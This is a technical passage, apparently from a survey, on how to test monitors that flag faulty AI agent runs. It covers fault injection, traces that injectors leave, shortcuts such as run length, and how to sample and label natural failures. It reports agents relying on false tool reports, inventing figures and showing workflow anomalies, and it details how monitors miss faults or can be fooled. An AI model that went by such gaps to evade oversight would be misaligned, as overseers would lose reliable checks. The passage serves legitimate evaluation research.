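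Some common scores can be high even when a monitor flags almost every run. A smaller judge, with eight billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its detection rate was 99%. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. Its paired discrimination, however, was slightly below zero.

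### Paired results for seven verifiers

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has 637 fault-control pairs across 13 fault families, which allow the same comparison. The verifiers it tests judge whether a run meets a stated criterion, such as "the specified call occurred before the final reply". A false alarm is a wrong verdict on the control. Sauron is the paper's own verifier, and all seven set-ups used the same language model.

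| Verifier | Evidence available besides the final reply | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Run record and final state | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric with record | Run record | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf with record | Run record and final state | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Run record and workspace files | 78% | 42% | +0.36 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
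| Archipelago | Changes to the final state | 58% | 50% | +0.08 |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Agent-as-a-Judge detected slightly more faults than Gandalf with the record, but it also raised six times as many false alarms, so its paired score is much lower. A negative score means that a verifier gave the "faulty" verdict more often to controls than to faulty runs. Autorubric with the record scored −0.94 in one family, where the stored state contradicted the agent's report. Autorubric could read the report but could not inspect the stored state.

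A verifier that always answered "met" would average 1/13, or about 0.08, on this test. It would score zero in twelve families and +1 in the other, where a service error prevents an action that the agent did attempt. The criterion in that family requires only an attempt, so "met" is the right verdict for both versions. Archipelago's overall score is no better than this baseline, although it did well on the two families in which the fault was in the final state.

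### Passing clean runs through the injector

Paired discrimination does not control for traces left by the injector. A classifier that detects the extra space the injector adds after each colon gets a perfect score, because it flags every faulty run and no clean parent. Sending clean runs through the injector without adding a fault controls for these traces. The injector intercepts the same call, reads the result, writes it back and lets the run continue, but leaves the content correct.

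This gives the refund developers three flag rates to compare. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of untouched clean runs, 55% of clean runs that have been through the injector and 60% of faulty runs. Paired discrimination is 0.55 when faulty runs are compared with the untouched runs but 0.05 when they are compared with the clean runs that went through the injector, so nearly all of the apparent detection came from the injector.

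A no-fault control should copy as much of the injection as possible. If the injector replaces an order record with an outdated one, the control might replace it with a fresh copy of the current one. If the injector pauses a run to cause a timeout, a control that skips the pause tests only whether the rest of the injector sets off the monitor.

Two families in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* come close to this design. In the first, the faulty version has an added sentence claiming an action the agent never took, while the control has an added sentence claiming an action that the record confirms. A verifier that objected to any added sentence would flag both versions. In the second, both versions have an added statement that the agent sent nothing outside the company, but the faulty version also has an added message that the agent sent outside the company. That message could still show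 signs of having been inserted.

In most of the other families, the control is the unedited original, so the pairs can't show whether a verifier detects the fault or the traces of inserting it. This matters less for these verifiers than it would for a trained classifier, because a general-purpose model that has never trained on the injector's output can't have learned its patterns, though it could still notice a clumsy edit.

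### Training a simple baseline to find the injection

A no-fault pass tests whether a particular monitor relies on traces left by the injection, while a simple baseline can reveal whether there are any such traces for a monitor to find. The developers train a small classifier to tell injected runs from clean ones using only features that should carry no information about the fault, such as spacing, the order of fields, the number of decimal places in timestamps and the length of the record. As in any other test, runs with the same parent have to stay on the same side of the split. If the classifier's AUROC is well above 0.5, the injected runs are recognisable for reasons other than the fault.

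Some faults change these features themselves, as when a timeout slows a run or truncation shortens a record. Training the same baseline to distinguish no-fault passes from untouched runs avoids confusing these effects with the injector's, because the two groups differ only in whether the injector was used.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a check of this kind to their own injected faults and rejected them. Their first set used 188 successful runs of agents that repair software. Each step that touches a file has a link to the previous step that touched it. The injector either pointed one link at an older step, to imitate reliance on stale data, or deleted it, to imitate an action with no basis. Every link in the clean runs followed the rule, so a baseline that looked only for violations of this rule found all 188 faults and flagged none of the clean runs, without analysing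 what the agent was doing.

They then built a second set from customer-service runs. This time they replaced a value that the agent passed to a tool, such as an identifier, with a similar value from another run, and recomputed all the links from the edited record so that no link was out of place any more. They judged both sets by five criteria, and a set has to pass all five.

| Criterion for a defensible injected fault | First set: edited links | Second set: edited values |
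|---|---|---|
| The fault corresponds to a documented kind of agent failure | Passed | Undetermined |
| No baseline can find it just from how it was made | Failed | Undetermined |
| Faulty runs resemble clean runs overall | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| The label does not depend on any detector | Passed | Passed |
| Human reviewers confirm real faults, in data without guessed links | Not met | Not met |

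The second set is rated "undetermined" on the second criterion because Zhao and colleagues had shown for only three of the six baselines that the baseline would find a trace of editing if there were one. All six tested for signs of editing, such as an odd format or a telling position, and none could distinguish edited runs from clean ones, with AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.512. For the other three, this result could mean either that there was no trace or that the baseline could not detect it. The refund developers could check their own baseline by planting an obvious trace, such as the extra space, and confirming that the baseline detects it.

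Testing a scorer that knows exactly what the injector did can also reveal bugs in the evaluation. In an early version of the second test, every baseline scored zero at locating the edited step, and the set appeared to fail. The informed scorer also scored zero, which should have been impossible. The evaluation code had accidentally removed the edited step from the list of possible answers.

Until a set passes all five criteria, Zhao and colleagues use it only to study how detectors respond to a known change, not to judge how well detectors find faults. This restriction seems right for the first set. The second set may well be sound, but nobody has yet shown that a person reading the run would consider its faults to be faults.

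### When the clean runs are too uniform

When clean runs are all alike, faulty runs can be easy to recognise even if the injector leaves no mark on them. Every clean run in Mohammadi's test follows the same six-step script. A rule requiring exactly those steps in that order caught all 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. When a language model ran the support desk instead of the script, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs in which an existing set of eight rules found nothing wrong, mostly because the agent had passed the case to a person more than once. The rule was detecting departures from the script, which an unscripted agent makes often.

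The scripted replies caused another problem. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price when it should have kept back a restocking fee, but the injector left the correct, lower amount in the reply. The language model running the desk stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A judge that reads the whole run could therefore catch the injected fault from a mismatch that a real agent might never produce. The step-checking judge didn't always need the mismatch, since it also caught all 25 skipped eligibility checks in which the refund and the reply agreed. But the mismatch was present in all 50 faults in which the agent checked eligibility and then ignored the authorised amount, so nobody can tell whether the judge relied on it there.

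Collecting clean runs from the real agent, including its detours and repeated calls, makes both problems less likely. The run with the injected fault should also continue live after the fault, so that later steps reflect its effects.

### Confirming that the fault fired and left evidence

As with faults written by outsiders, a miss counts against the monitor only if the fault fired and left evidence in the monitor's input. A comparison with the clean parent can confirm this. For the judge that saw only the request and reply, the comparison would have shown no difference in 200 of the 300 faulty runs before anyone spent money on verdicts.

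Finding a difference isn't always enough, because the difference may look normal. *SSCBench* examines this for four faults in simulated airline and shop tasks. The faults fired in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. One of them blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool reports success. The failure can show up only if the agent chooses to check the reservation afterwards.

In 101 of the runs with this fault, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 17 of these runs, the agent received the contrary evidence before it first used the report. In 27 it received the evidence afterwards, and in 57 it never did. Only the 17 runs can support a claim that the agent ignored evidence it already had. In the 57, a monitor reading the same record as the agent had no contradiction to find.

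Automated judges were much better at recognising that an agent had relied on an injected fault when the run contained evidence against the false information. The benchmark's researchers adapted AgentRx to make this judgement and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on runs with all four faults. The judge recognised 93% of the cases of reliance when the contrary evidence arrived before the agent first used the false information, 90% when it arrived later, and 9% when it never arrived. A single detection rate for all these runs would depend mainly on how many of each sort the test contained.

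The mix also depends on the agent. With the blocked reservation change, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30. The same monitor could therefore seem much better on one agent than on another. Even the same agent given the same fault again did not always get the evidence at the same point, so testers have to check every run, not just once for each fault.

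Comparing faulted runs with their clean parents doesn't show whether a monitor distinguishes harmless faults from harmful ones. Another judge in *SSCBench* had to decide whether the agent had relied on the false information. It wrongly answered yes for 16 of 20 runs in which the fault was present but the agent had not relied on it, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. Paired discrimination would count those 16 answers as successes, but they are false alarms if the monitor is meant to flag failures rather than faults. A tester interested in failures therefore needs harmless faulted runs as controls, in addition to the clean parents.

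### Shortcuts in runs that nobody injected

Natural failures contain no injector traces, but they can have shortcuts of their own, some of which come from how people label them. Naagarajan and Streif show this for the task of naming the step at which a run went irreversibly wrong. On three groups of failed customer-service runs, a rule that used only the run's length and always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

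The last-step rule did so well because most of the agents had given up. To find the decisive step, the researchers replayed each run and looked for the first database change that made the correct outcome unreachable. Only 66 of a larger set of 596 failures had such a step. The rest could still have been corrected when the run ended, so the researchers instead labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. When they scored only failures whose decisive step the replay had confirmed, the rule did little better than chance.

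None of the methods the researchers tested beat the rule on those three groups. Part of the problem was that judges interpreted the label differently and tended to name an early cause. After the researchers told a judge that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% on one group and 31% on another, still below the rule's 88% and 67%. The researchers recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best of three fixed answers: the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, they choose the best answer on half of the runs and score it on the other half.

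Run length is a similar shortcut for detecting failure. In the software-repair runs of *CatchBench*, failed runs tend to be shorter than successful ones. Adding information about the links between steps improved AUROC by 0.147 over a linear model of run size, but changed it by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to 0.015) when the model could also fit a curve. The linear model had not made full use of run length, and the links may have made up for that. On customer-service runs, adding the links improved AUROC by about 0.045 with either model.

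The direction of the shortcut can also vary between tasks. Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740 for airline tasks, where failed runs were longer, and 0.456 for shop tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. A length baseline fitted to both sets of tasks together would be too weak a comparison for the airline runs.

The choice of language model to play the customer in these runs can also affect a detector's score. A detector based on the run's text reached an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.547 when a different model did. The AUROC of a detector based on the agent's internal activations barely changed, going from 0.781 to 0.810. The agent and its settings were the same in both tests, so a developer who had used only GPT-4o would have had no reason to suspect that the text detector's performance depended on the customer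 model.

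## Collecting and labelling natural failures

The refund monitor could pass every test described so far and still miss most of the failures that reach customers, because people devised and built all of its test faults, and many real failures are hard to imagine or build. A natural-failure arm therefore tests the frozen monitor on failures that nobody injected.

### What injection leaves out

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant agent. In one, the agent noted a finished task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that file for a control signal, and any text in it acted as an instruction for the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours, although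 every component was working as designed.

Few designers would have put this on a list of faults. The system already had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. When Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents, the checks in place beforehand would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring, but these incidents guided the repair, so that figure doesn't show how well the new checks would detect other kinds of fault.

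Real failures also combine several faults. In another of Wu's incidents, a malformed character cut a request short and the receiving program returned an error. A logging mistake then put the error text among notes meant for a language model. The model was asked to find themes in the notes and wrote a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the system sent to the user. An injector that returns a malformed result reproduces only the start of this chain. The rest depends on weaknesses that the injector's designer would already have to know about.

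Injected faults tend to be more abrupt and more regular than natural ones. Dubey found that sudden changes of goal were fairly easy to detect (66% to 86% were caught on four of five datasets), but every monitor that scored how surprising each single step was missed slow drift. Zhang and colleagues made their looping fault repeat an identical call so that it would be visible without disturbing the rest of the run, but an agent that loops on its own may reword its request each time.

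Some failures can't be planted in a live run. Dubey gives fabrication as an example. An injector controls what a tool returns, but it can't make the model invent a figure. Someone can edit an invented figure into the record afterwards, but the model's uncertainty, timing and later steps will still come from a run in which it invented nothing.

### Artificial and real faults in ordinary software

Software engineers have studied for decades whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared artificial faults, called mutants, with 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each real fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added one test that exposed it. If the new test also detected mutants that the old suite had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to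 mutants.

They found such coupling for 73% of the faults. Some of this coupling arose because the new test ran code that no earlier test had reached. When the new test reached no new code, it killed additional mutants in only 59% of cases. Of the 95 uncoupled faults, 32 could be imitated with better mutation rules, but no obvious rule could imitate the other 63. In most of those, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which no small edit to a correct program reproduces.

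Mutants were more useful for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues generated thousands of suites and, for 194 of the faults, compared the suites that found the fault with those that did not. For 182 of the 194, the suites that found the fault also detected significantly more mutants, even when the comparison covered only code that both suites ran. If the same holds for agent monitors, injected faults could show which of two monitors is better, but not what share of real failures either one catches.

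The researchers in this study started from 1,179 bug fixes and kept only the faults that they could reproduce with an automated test and separate from other changes, so the real faults were not a random sample. This excluded faults that are hard to reproduce, which may be the ones that mutants resemble least.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how closely artificial faults resemble real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that generated mutants resemble real faults, but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, so a score on hand-made faults can be too low as well as too high. However, only one of their programs contained real faults, and Just and colleagues report that another team, using a different mutation tool on that program, found only a weak correlation. *How Closely are Common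 Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter measure of coupling, based on how many tests fail and why. It found a strongly coupled mutant for 51% of 144 real faults, but only about 10% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), on fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, cautions that a mutant can be useful for testing without resembling the faults left in production.

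Why real faults escape testing is the subject of Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*. They studied 119 bug reports from users of Eclipse plug-ins, the OpenOffice office suite and the web-content system Nuxeo. They judged that 83 of the faults (70%) would have been very hard to find before release, for four reasons:

- Too many combinations. In OpenOffice, text in brackets disappeared when a user changed a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics. This was the most common reason.
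- Undocumented conditions in the program. One plug-in failed on folders whose names ended in a space.
- Undocumented conditions in the environment. Under heavy load, a Java system reordered some operations and caused a crash.
- Conditions that did not exist yet. One plug-in ignored code that used a Java feature released after the plug-in's developers had tested it.

Of the 70 failures with enough information to tell, 54 took no more than three steps once the program was in a vulnerable state, so the hard part was knowing which state to set up. Of all 83 failures, 44 gave no sign that a user without special knowledge would recognise. The 70% figure partly reflects the researchers' judgement, because they did not always have a specification showing what the testers could have known. It also covers only faults that had already escaped testing.

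A small comparison suggests that AI agents could behave differently on real cases than on planted faults. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, had three models look for the causes of faults in databases. On planted faults, the models named the right cause in 11%, 19% and 43% of runs. On ten incidents built around faulty queries that real users had reported, they were right in 10%, 45% and 70%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but they opened the incident reports in at most 3.5% of runs with planted faults and in every run with a real query, where the report was the only statement of what the user had wanted. Developers who tested only on planted faults might have concluded that these models ignore incident reports.

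### Drawing the sample

The refund developers choose a source of runs, such as every refund conversation in March, before they see how the monitor scores on it. If they saw its scores for several months first, they could pick the month on which it scored best.

They then label either all of those runs or a random sample. Relying on complaints alone would distort the picture, because customers complain about being underpaid but usually not about being paid twice. In Wu's system, people reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, so failures that looked normal to those readers are likely to be under-represented. Choosing runs by the monitor's own flags is even worse, because every failure people find will be one the monitor caught, and its measured detection rate will be 100%.

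Random sampling takes a lot of work when failures are rare. The developers can do less by reading every run that led to a complaint and a random share of the rest, then weighting the results. In this invented example, they read one in 20 of the runs without a complaint, so each failure found among them counts as 20.

| Group | Runs | Runs read | Failures found | Failures the monitor flagged | Estimated failures in the whole group |
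|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 200 | 200 | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| No complaint | 9,800 | 490 | 5 | 1 | 100 |

Estimated detection rate = (64 + 20 × 1) / (80 + 20 × 5) = 84/180 = 47%

The monitor catches 80% of the failures that led to complaints, so a test based on complaints alone would have been far too favourable. The 47% estimate is imprecise because the group without complaints contributed only five failures.

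The healthy runs have to come from the same period as the failures, with the same tools, model and settings. If they came from an older version of the agent, the monitor could separate them from the failures by version. Labellers also need to confirm that these runs are healthy, since a run can fail without anyone complaining.

### Labelling outcome, cause and onset

Each run needs a label for its outcome, and each failure also needs labels for its cause and its onset, the step at which it began. The developers can often determine the outcome by comparing the payment ledger with the refund policy. Labelling the cause and onset takes more judgement because no fault injector has recorded them.

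In *AgentRx*, three annotators read failed runs step by step and marked every point where the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, with a short description and a reason. For each run, they then identified the critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered, and assigned the run one cause based on that step. They merged similar descriptions into categories until new runs added no more categories. They then froze the definitions and used them to label the remaining runs and relabel the earlier ones.

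Marking every failure first matters because many runs contain several. The 44 runs from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of several agents, contained 295 failures. In one run, an earlier dataset had labelled an error as decisive, but the system recovered from it by handing the work from its web agent to its file agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path. Whether an alarm at the first of these errors counts as early or wrong depends on the definition used, so the refund developers should record both the first error and the critical step.

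Two people should label each run separately, without seeing the monitor's scores or flags. A flag could prompt an annotator to search harder for a failure in that run, which would make the monitor look more accurate than it is. Comparing the two sets of labels also shows whether the definitions are clear. When two annotators on Shah and colleagues' project sorted software repositories into agent software and other software, their agreement rose from κ = 0.32 to 0.83 after they refined the criteria. For *AgentRx*, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.89 on 30 runs. Those runs came from the three sources that had shaped the categories, so agreement might be lower on runs from other sources.

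The readers also need a label for failures outside the ontology. Without one, they have to force an unfamiliar failure into the nearest category, and the test misses the cases it was meant to find. When *AgentRx*'s automatic tool labelled 1,022 runs from the MAST dataset, it gave 7.6% of them a cause, such as an invalid tool call, that matches none of MAST's failure modes. This share is only a rough guide, because the tool named the right cause in 46% to 66% of the runs that people had labelled.

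The developers should fix the rules for this label when they freeze the monitor. Otherwise they could improve a score afterwards by moving misses out of the known categories, as with the rule for admitting outsiders' faults. The readers should also write a short description of each failure outside the ontology, so that similar failures can later form a new category.

### Setting a minimum number of failures

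The developers decide in advance how many failures they need, and what they will do if they find fewer. Dubey set a minimum of ten fabrications before collecting 55 runs, found only two candidates, and therefore made no claim about how well the monitor detects fabrication. At that rate, ten candidates would have taken about 275 runs. Zhao and colleagues found natural cases of stale values at only 16 places in six customer-service runs, too few to build a test on. In those tasks the agent mostly replaces its own values and rarely reads one that somebody else has since changed.

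Ten failures can show that a monitor sometimes works, but they are too few to show how often, as with Xu and Tao's ten faults. If a monitor catches half the failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 33% to 67% with 30 failures and from 40% to 60% with 100. The minimum number of failures should apply to each group that gets its own score, because a set of 100 failures with only three outside the ontology provides almost no information about how well the monitor detects unfamiliar kinds.

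Labelling time limits how large these numbers can be. *AgentRx*'s annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or 62.5 hours for all 170. If 2% of refund runs fail, finding 30 failures by random sampling means reading about 1,500 runs. At ten minutes a run, that takes 250 hours, and a second reader doubles the total.

### What each source of failures distorts

Developers without enough failures of their own can look elsewhere, but every source favours some kinds of failure.

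| Source | Example | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Production incidents | 22 incidents from Wu | Only failures that somebody noticed and investigated |
| Annotated failed runs | 170 runs in *AgentRx* | Mostly benchmark tasks; no healthy runs |
| Issue reports | 385 faults from Shah and colleagues | Mostly faults that developers could reproduce and fix |
| Provoked failures | 11 failures in 30 runs by Dubey | Unusual conditions alter failed and healthy runs alike |

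Wu's collection leaves out crashes that were immediately obvious and failures that nobody had noticed by the time the study ended. Wu, who owns the system, classified the incidents with an AI assistant that had helped build the system, and nobody independent checked the labels. A run monitor cannot detect some of the incidents. For example, one daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler, so there was no record to read. The refund developers should count such cases separately from the monitor's misses.

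*AgentRx* contains only failed runs, so it can be used to measure a monitor's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate. Its mix of failures also depends on how its researchers chose the runs. For one part of the set, they took five runs from each of nine task areas, regardless of how common failures were in each area. Another risk is that a language-model judge's underlying model may have been trained on public runs.

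Shah and colleagues drew their faults from closed issues and accepted code changes in 40 popular Python projects. Their filters aimed to remove user mistakes and problems that developers could not reproduce. More than half of the 385 faults came from frameworks for building agents, and only 37 from finished applications. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software the project relied on (21.9%). Failures in which a model misinterprets a customer's request without any visible error are less likely to lead to a code fix, so they are probably under-represented.

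Issue reports are better for checking an ontology than for scoring a monitor. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said that Shah and colleagues' list of faults covered those they had met. Developers can get runs from such reports by restoring the software to its state before the fix, which gives a new run with a real fault. Kwok and colleagues do this for data pipelines and keep a case only if the symptom appears before the fix and disappears after it.

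Provocation means making natural failures more likely without inserting any. Dubey raised the agent's sampling temperature to 0.9, which makes its choice of words more random. Of 30 runs, 11 failed. Seven ended without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. Stronger provocation produced 26 fabrications but left only two healthy runs, and Dubey needed 15 to fit the one-class monitor. Raising the temperature also changes the healthy runs, so false alarms in such a test may differ from those in normal use.

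Harder tasks can also provoke failures, provided they can be solved. *ProbeAgent* builds new tasks and gives each a program that checks the result and a reference solution. It validates each task before using it, which guards against blaming the agent for a broken task. But hard tasks may produce more unfinished work and fewer of the small slips that occur in routine refunds. Provoked failures should be scored separately from failures in ordinary use.

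### Whether this is the strongest test

Natural failures make the most realistic test, and it is tempting to treat a good score on them as the best evidence that a monitor detects unfamiliar faults. But the score depends heavily on which failures happen to be common. *AgentRx*'s labels show how much the mix can vary:

| Cause of failure | Shop tasks | Cloud incidents | Web and file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
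| Agent misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| User's request lacked needed information | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Safety or access rule blocked the agent | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Other causes | 46.2% | 47.7% | 45.4% |

A monitor that caught every misread output and every blocked action but nothing else would detect 21% of the failures in the shop tasks, 33% in the cloud incidents and 55% in the web and file tasks. The rates differ only because these two kinds of failure make up a different share of each set.

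Splitting the score by ontology label separates the monitor's ability from the mix. Suppose the refund developers collect 100 natural failures:

| Ontology label | Failures | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known category | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Outside the ontology | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 76 | 76% |

The overall 76% comes mostly from faults the monitor was built to detect. The 20% is the relevant figure for unfamiliar faults, but it is also the least certain, with a 95% interval from 8% to 42%.

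Even that figure has to be read alongside the grades the developers gave the held-out categories for cause, symptom and evidence, because all four detected cases may have ended in a familiar error message.

Natural failures also can't show whether the monitor missed the other 16 because it lacked exposure to such faults or because they were hard to detect anyway. Natural failures have no clean parents, and there may be only one or two of each kind. The matched comparison in a held-out-ontology test can separate these two explanations, but it can't show whether the held-out categories matter in practice. For example, the refund monitor's poor result on held-out stale data wouldn't matter in a shop whose records are never out of date.

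The developers can also use natural failures to choose what to inject next. If the agent lost the order number midway in five of the 16 misses, they can inject that fault at different steps and in different requests, and measure the detection rate on a hundred runs instead of five.

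## What tests on natural failures have found

Dubey scored the same agent monitor on injected faults and on natural failures, which tests fairly directly whether a good score on injected faults predicts a good score on natural ones. The monitor scored poorly on the natural failures. The study includes few of them, and the agent ran under different settings when they occurred, but some of the study's other results help explain the poor score.

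### Dubey's monitor on injected faults

The monitor adds up its errors in predicting each step of a run, with separate totals for the content of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the agent's actions and timing. The alarm uses the highest total, so a fault that affects only one of them can still trigger it.

The monitor's advantage is largest on faults that occur well before the end of a run, because its totals need time to grow. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that has no memory of earlier steps, using 1,002 runs with injected faults. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when the run continued for at least nine steps after it.

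Detection also depended on the type of fault. Dubey measured detection on nine sets of runs by real agents, and some sets did not contain every type.

| Injected fault | Detection rate across the sets |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100%; at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed JSON | 5% to 50% |
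| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor mostly did well on faults that change what the agent does but badly on faults that change only the content it receives. Dubey later improved detection of corrupted content by adding content features.

### Thirty runs without injection

Dubey's 30 high-temperature runs produced 11 natural failures, mostly missing answers and invented counts. With its original calibration, the monitor caught one of the three invented counts. The versions of the monitor that Dubey tried had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42 for telling failed runs from healthy ones.

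An AUROC below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to score lower than healthy ones. The runs that ended without an answer may explain this, since stopping early gives the totals less time to grow. The result could also be chance, because with 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, an AUROC of 0.42 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. That interval includes 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing, but not the AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.9 that the monitor reached on several injected sets.

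The monitor also flagged 36% of healthy runs, even when its baseline was fitted to healthy runs at the same high temperature. Dubey doesn't treat detections at that false-alarm rate as evidence that the monitor is usable.

The five-line completion check caught all seven runs that ended without an answer and raised no false alarms in the 30 runs. This result was almost certain in advance, because the check looks for exactly this problem. It shows that a developer who has thought of a category of failure can cover it with little code, but it doesn't show that the check detects unfamiliar failures.

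Dubey's planned follow-up on invented figures produced only two candidate cases, too few to test detection.

The natural runs differed from the injected ones in temperature as well as in the source of their failures. The agent ran at 0.9 instead of its normal 0.2, which can raise the monitor's surprise score even when nothing is wrong. The 30 runs can't show how much of the poor result came from the temperature rather than the failures.

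Another of Dubey's comparisons provides a little evidence about natural failures. Dubey applied the monitor to runs at both temperatures in which the agent had gone wrong without an injected fault, often by making an arithmetic error.

| Temperature | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| 0.9 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

The monitor detected some natural failures, and more of them at the normal temperature. The temperature may explain part of the poor result on the 30 runs, although the failures at the two settings may also differ in kind. Even at the normal temperature, the false-alarm rate was well above the 5% Dubey usually aims for.

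### Checks that need no calibration

Dubey ran hand-written checks on the same runs. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checks whether the agent made every call the task required. At the normal temperature, the check on totals caught 60% of the failures, and the two together caught 96%. Neither flagged any of the 63 healthy runs.

Dubey had written the checks after looking at those failures, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the checks catch new ones. Dubey therefore froze the checks and collected 120 more runs on new tasks. The check on totals caught 54% of the new failures, and the two checks together caught 93%. Neither raised a false alarm on 64 healthy runs, but with that many runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

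The small drop is good evidence that Dubey had not tailored the checks to particular runs. However, most of the new failures were of a kind Dubey already knew about, so this was a same-ontology test on natural failures. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight cases with invented content.

The checks also worked unchanged on an agent that used a different model, Llama 3.1, where they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs. Whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on which model produced it, while normal wording and timing vary between models.

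### Other agent models and outside benchmarks

The monitor performed much worse when the agent's model changed. Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of an agent using Qwen 2.5, then applied it to an agent using Llama 3.1 with the same tasks, tools and injection plan. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. After Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the low score was due to the change of model rather than to especially hard faults.

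A similar test on a smaller Qwen model is harder to interpret. The transferred monitor again performed at chance, but refitting raised its AUROC only to 0.556, so the runs themselves may have been hard to monitor.

The monitor still ranked runs fairly well on two benchmarks that other groups had built. However, it detected only 37 of the 771 failed runs on AFTraj-2K, partly because its totals rarely had time to reach the threshold. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 27 of the 53 that continued for at least nine steps.

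On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31.1% of the unsafe runs. It caught 50.8% of those in which the agent took actions it should not have been allowed to take, but only 3.8% of those with inaccurate information. The monitor had also been weak at detecting content faults in the tests with injected faults.

### Planted and natural database incidents

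Kwok and colleagues tested database agents rather than monitors, but their results bear on whether performance on planted faults can predict performance on natural ones. The three models ranked in the same order on planted faults and on ten natural incidents. Each model attempted each natural incident twice, for a total of 60 runs, compared with 258 runs on planted faults.

The researchers also measured how far the two sets differed in their mix of fault families, using total-variation distance. For each family, take the difference between its share of one set and its share of the other, ignoring the sign. Then add these differences and halve the sum:

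distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ is the first family's share of the planted faults and q₁ is its share of the natural ones. Suppose half of the refund agent's planted faults are timeouts and half are stale data, while 80% of its natural failures come from timeouts and 20% from misread messages. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.5. It ranges from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no family in common.

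Kwok and colleagues found a distance of 1.0. Nearly all the natural incidents involved a query that ran without error but didn't compute what the user wanted, and the planted set contained no faults of that family. The models therefore ranked in the same order despite a complete change of fault family. This is weak evidence, because three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

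A larger comparison used 40 natural incidents and three newer models. The order was again the same, but the accuracy figures were very different.

| Model | Right cause, planted faults | Right cause, natural incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0 of 40 |

The model that did best on the planted faults also did best on natural incidents, but DeepSeek's accuracy differed by 36 percentage points between the two. The planted faults also came from a wider range of databases, so the change of fault family may not explain the whole difference.

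### Natural anomalies and altered runs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*OpenClawBench*, 2026) collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw agents using six language models on a public benchmark of tool-use tasks. They looked for anomalies in how the agent worked, such as writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request. Of the runs that passed the benchmark's own test, 9.3% had an anomaly. The anomalies arose without fault injection, but many did not lead to a wrong outcome.

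A language model labelled the runs, and the researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on those labels. They tested it on 2,646 further runs labelled by a language model. Two people had also labelled 300 of these test runs.

| Labels | Anomalous runs | Detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a language model | 391 of 2,646 | 81% | 7.3% | 0.729 |
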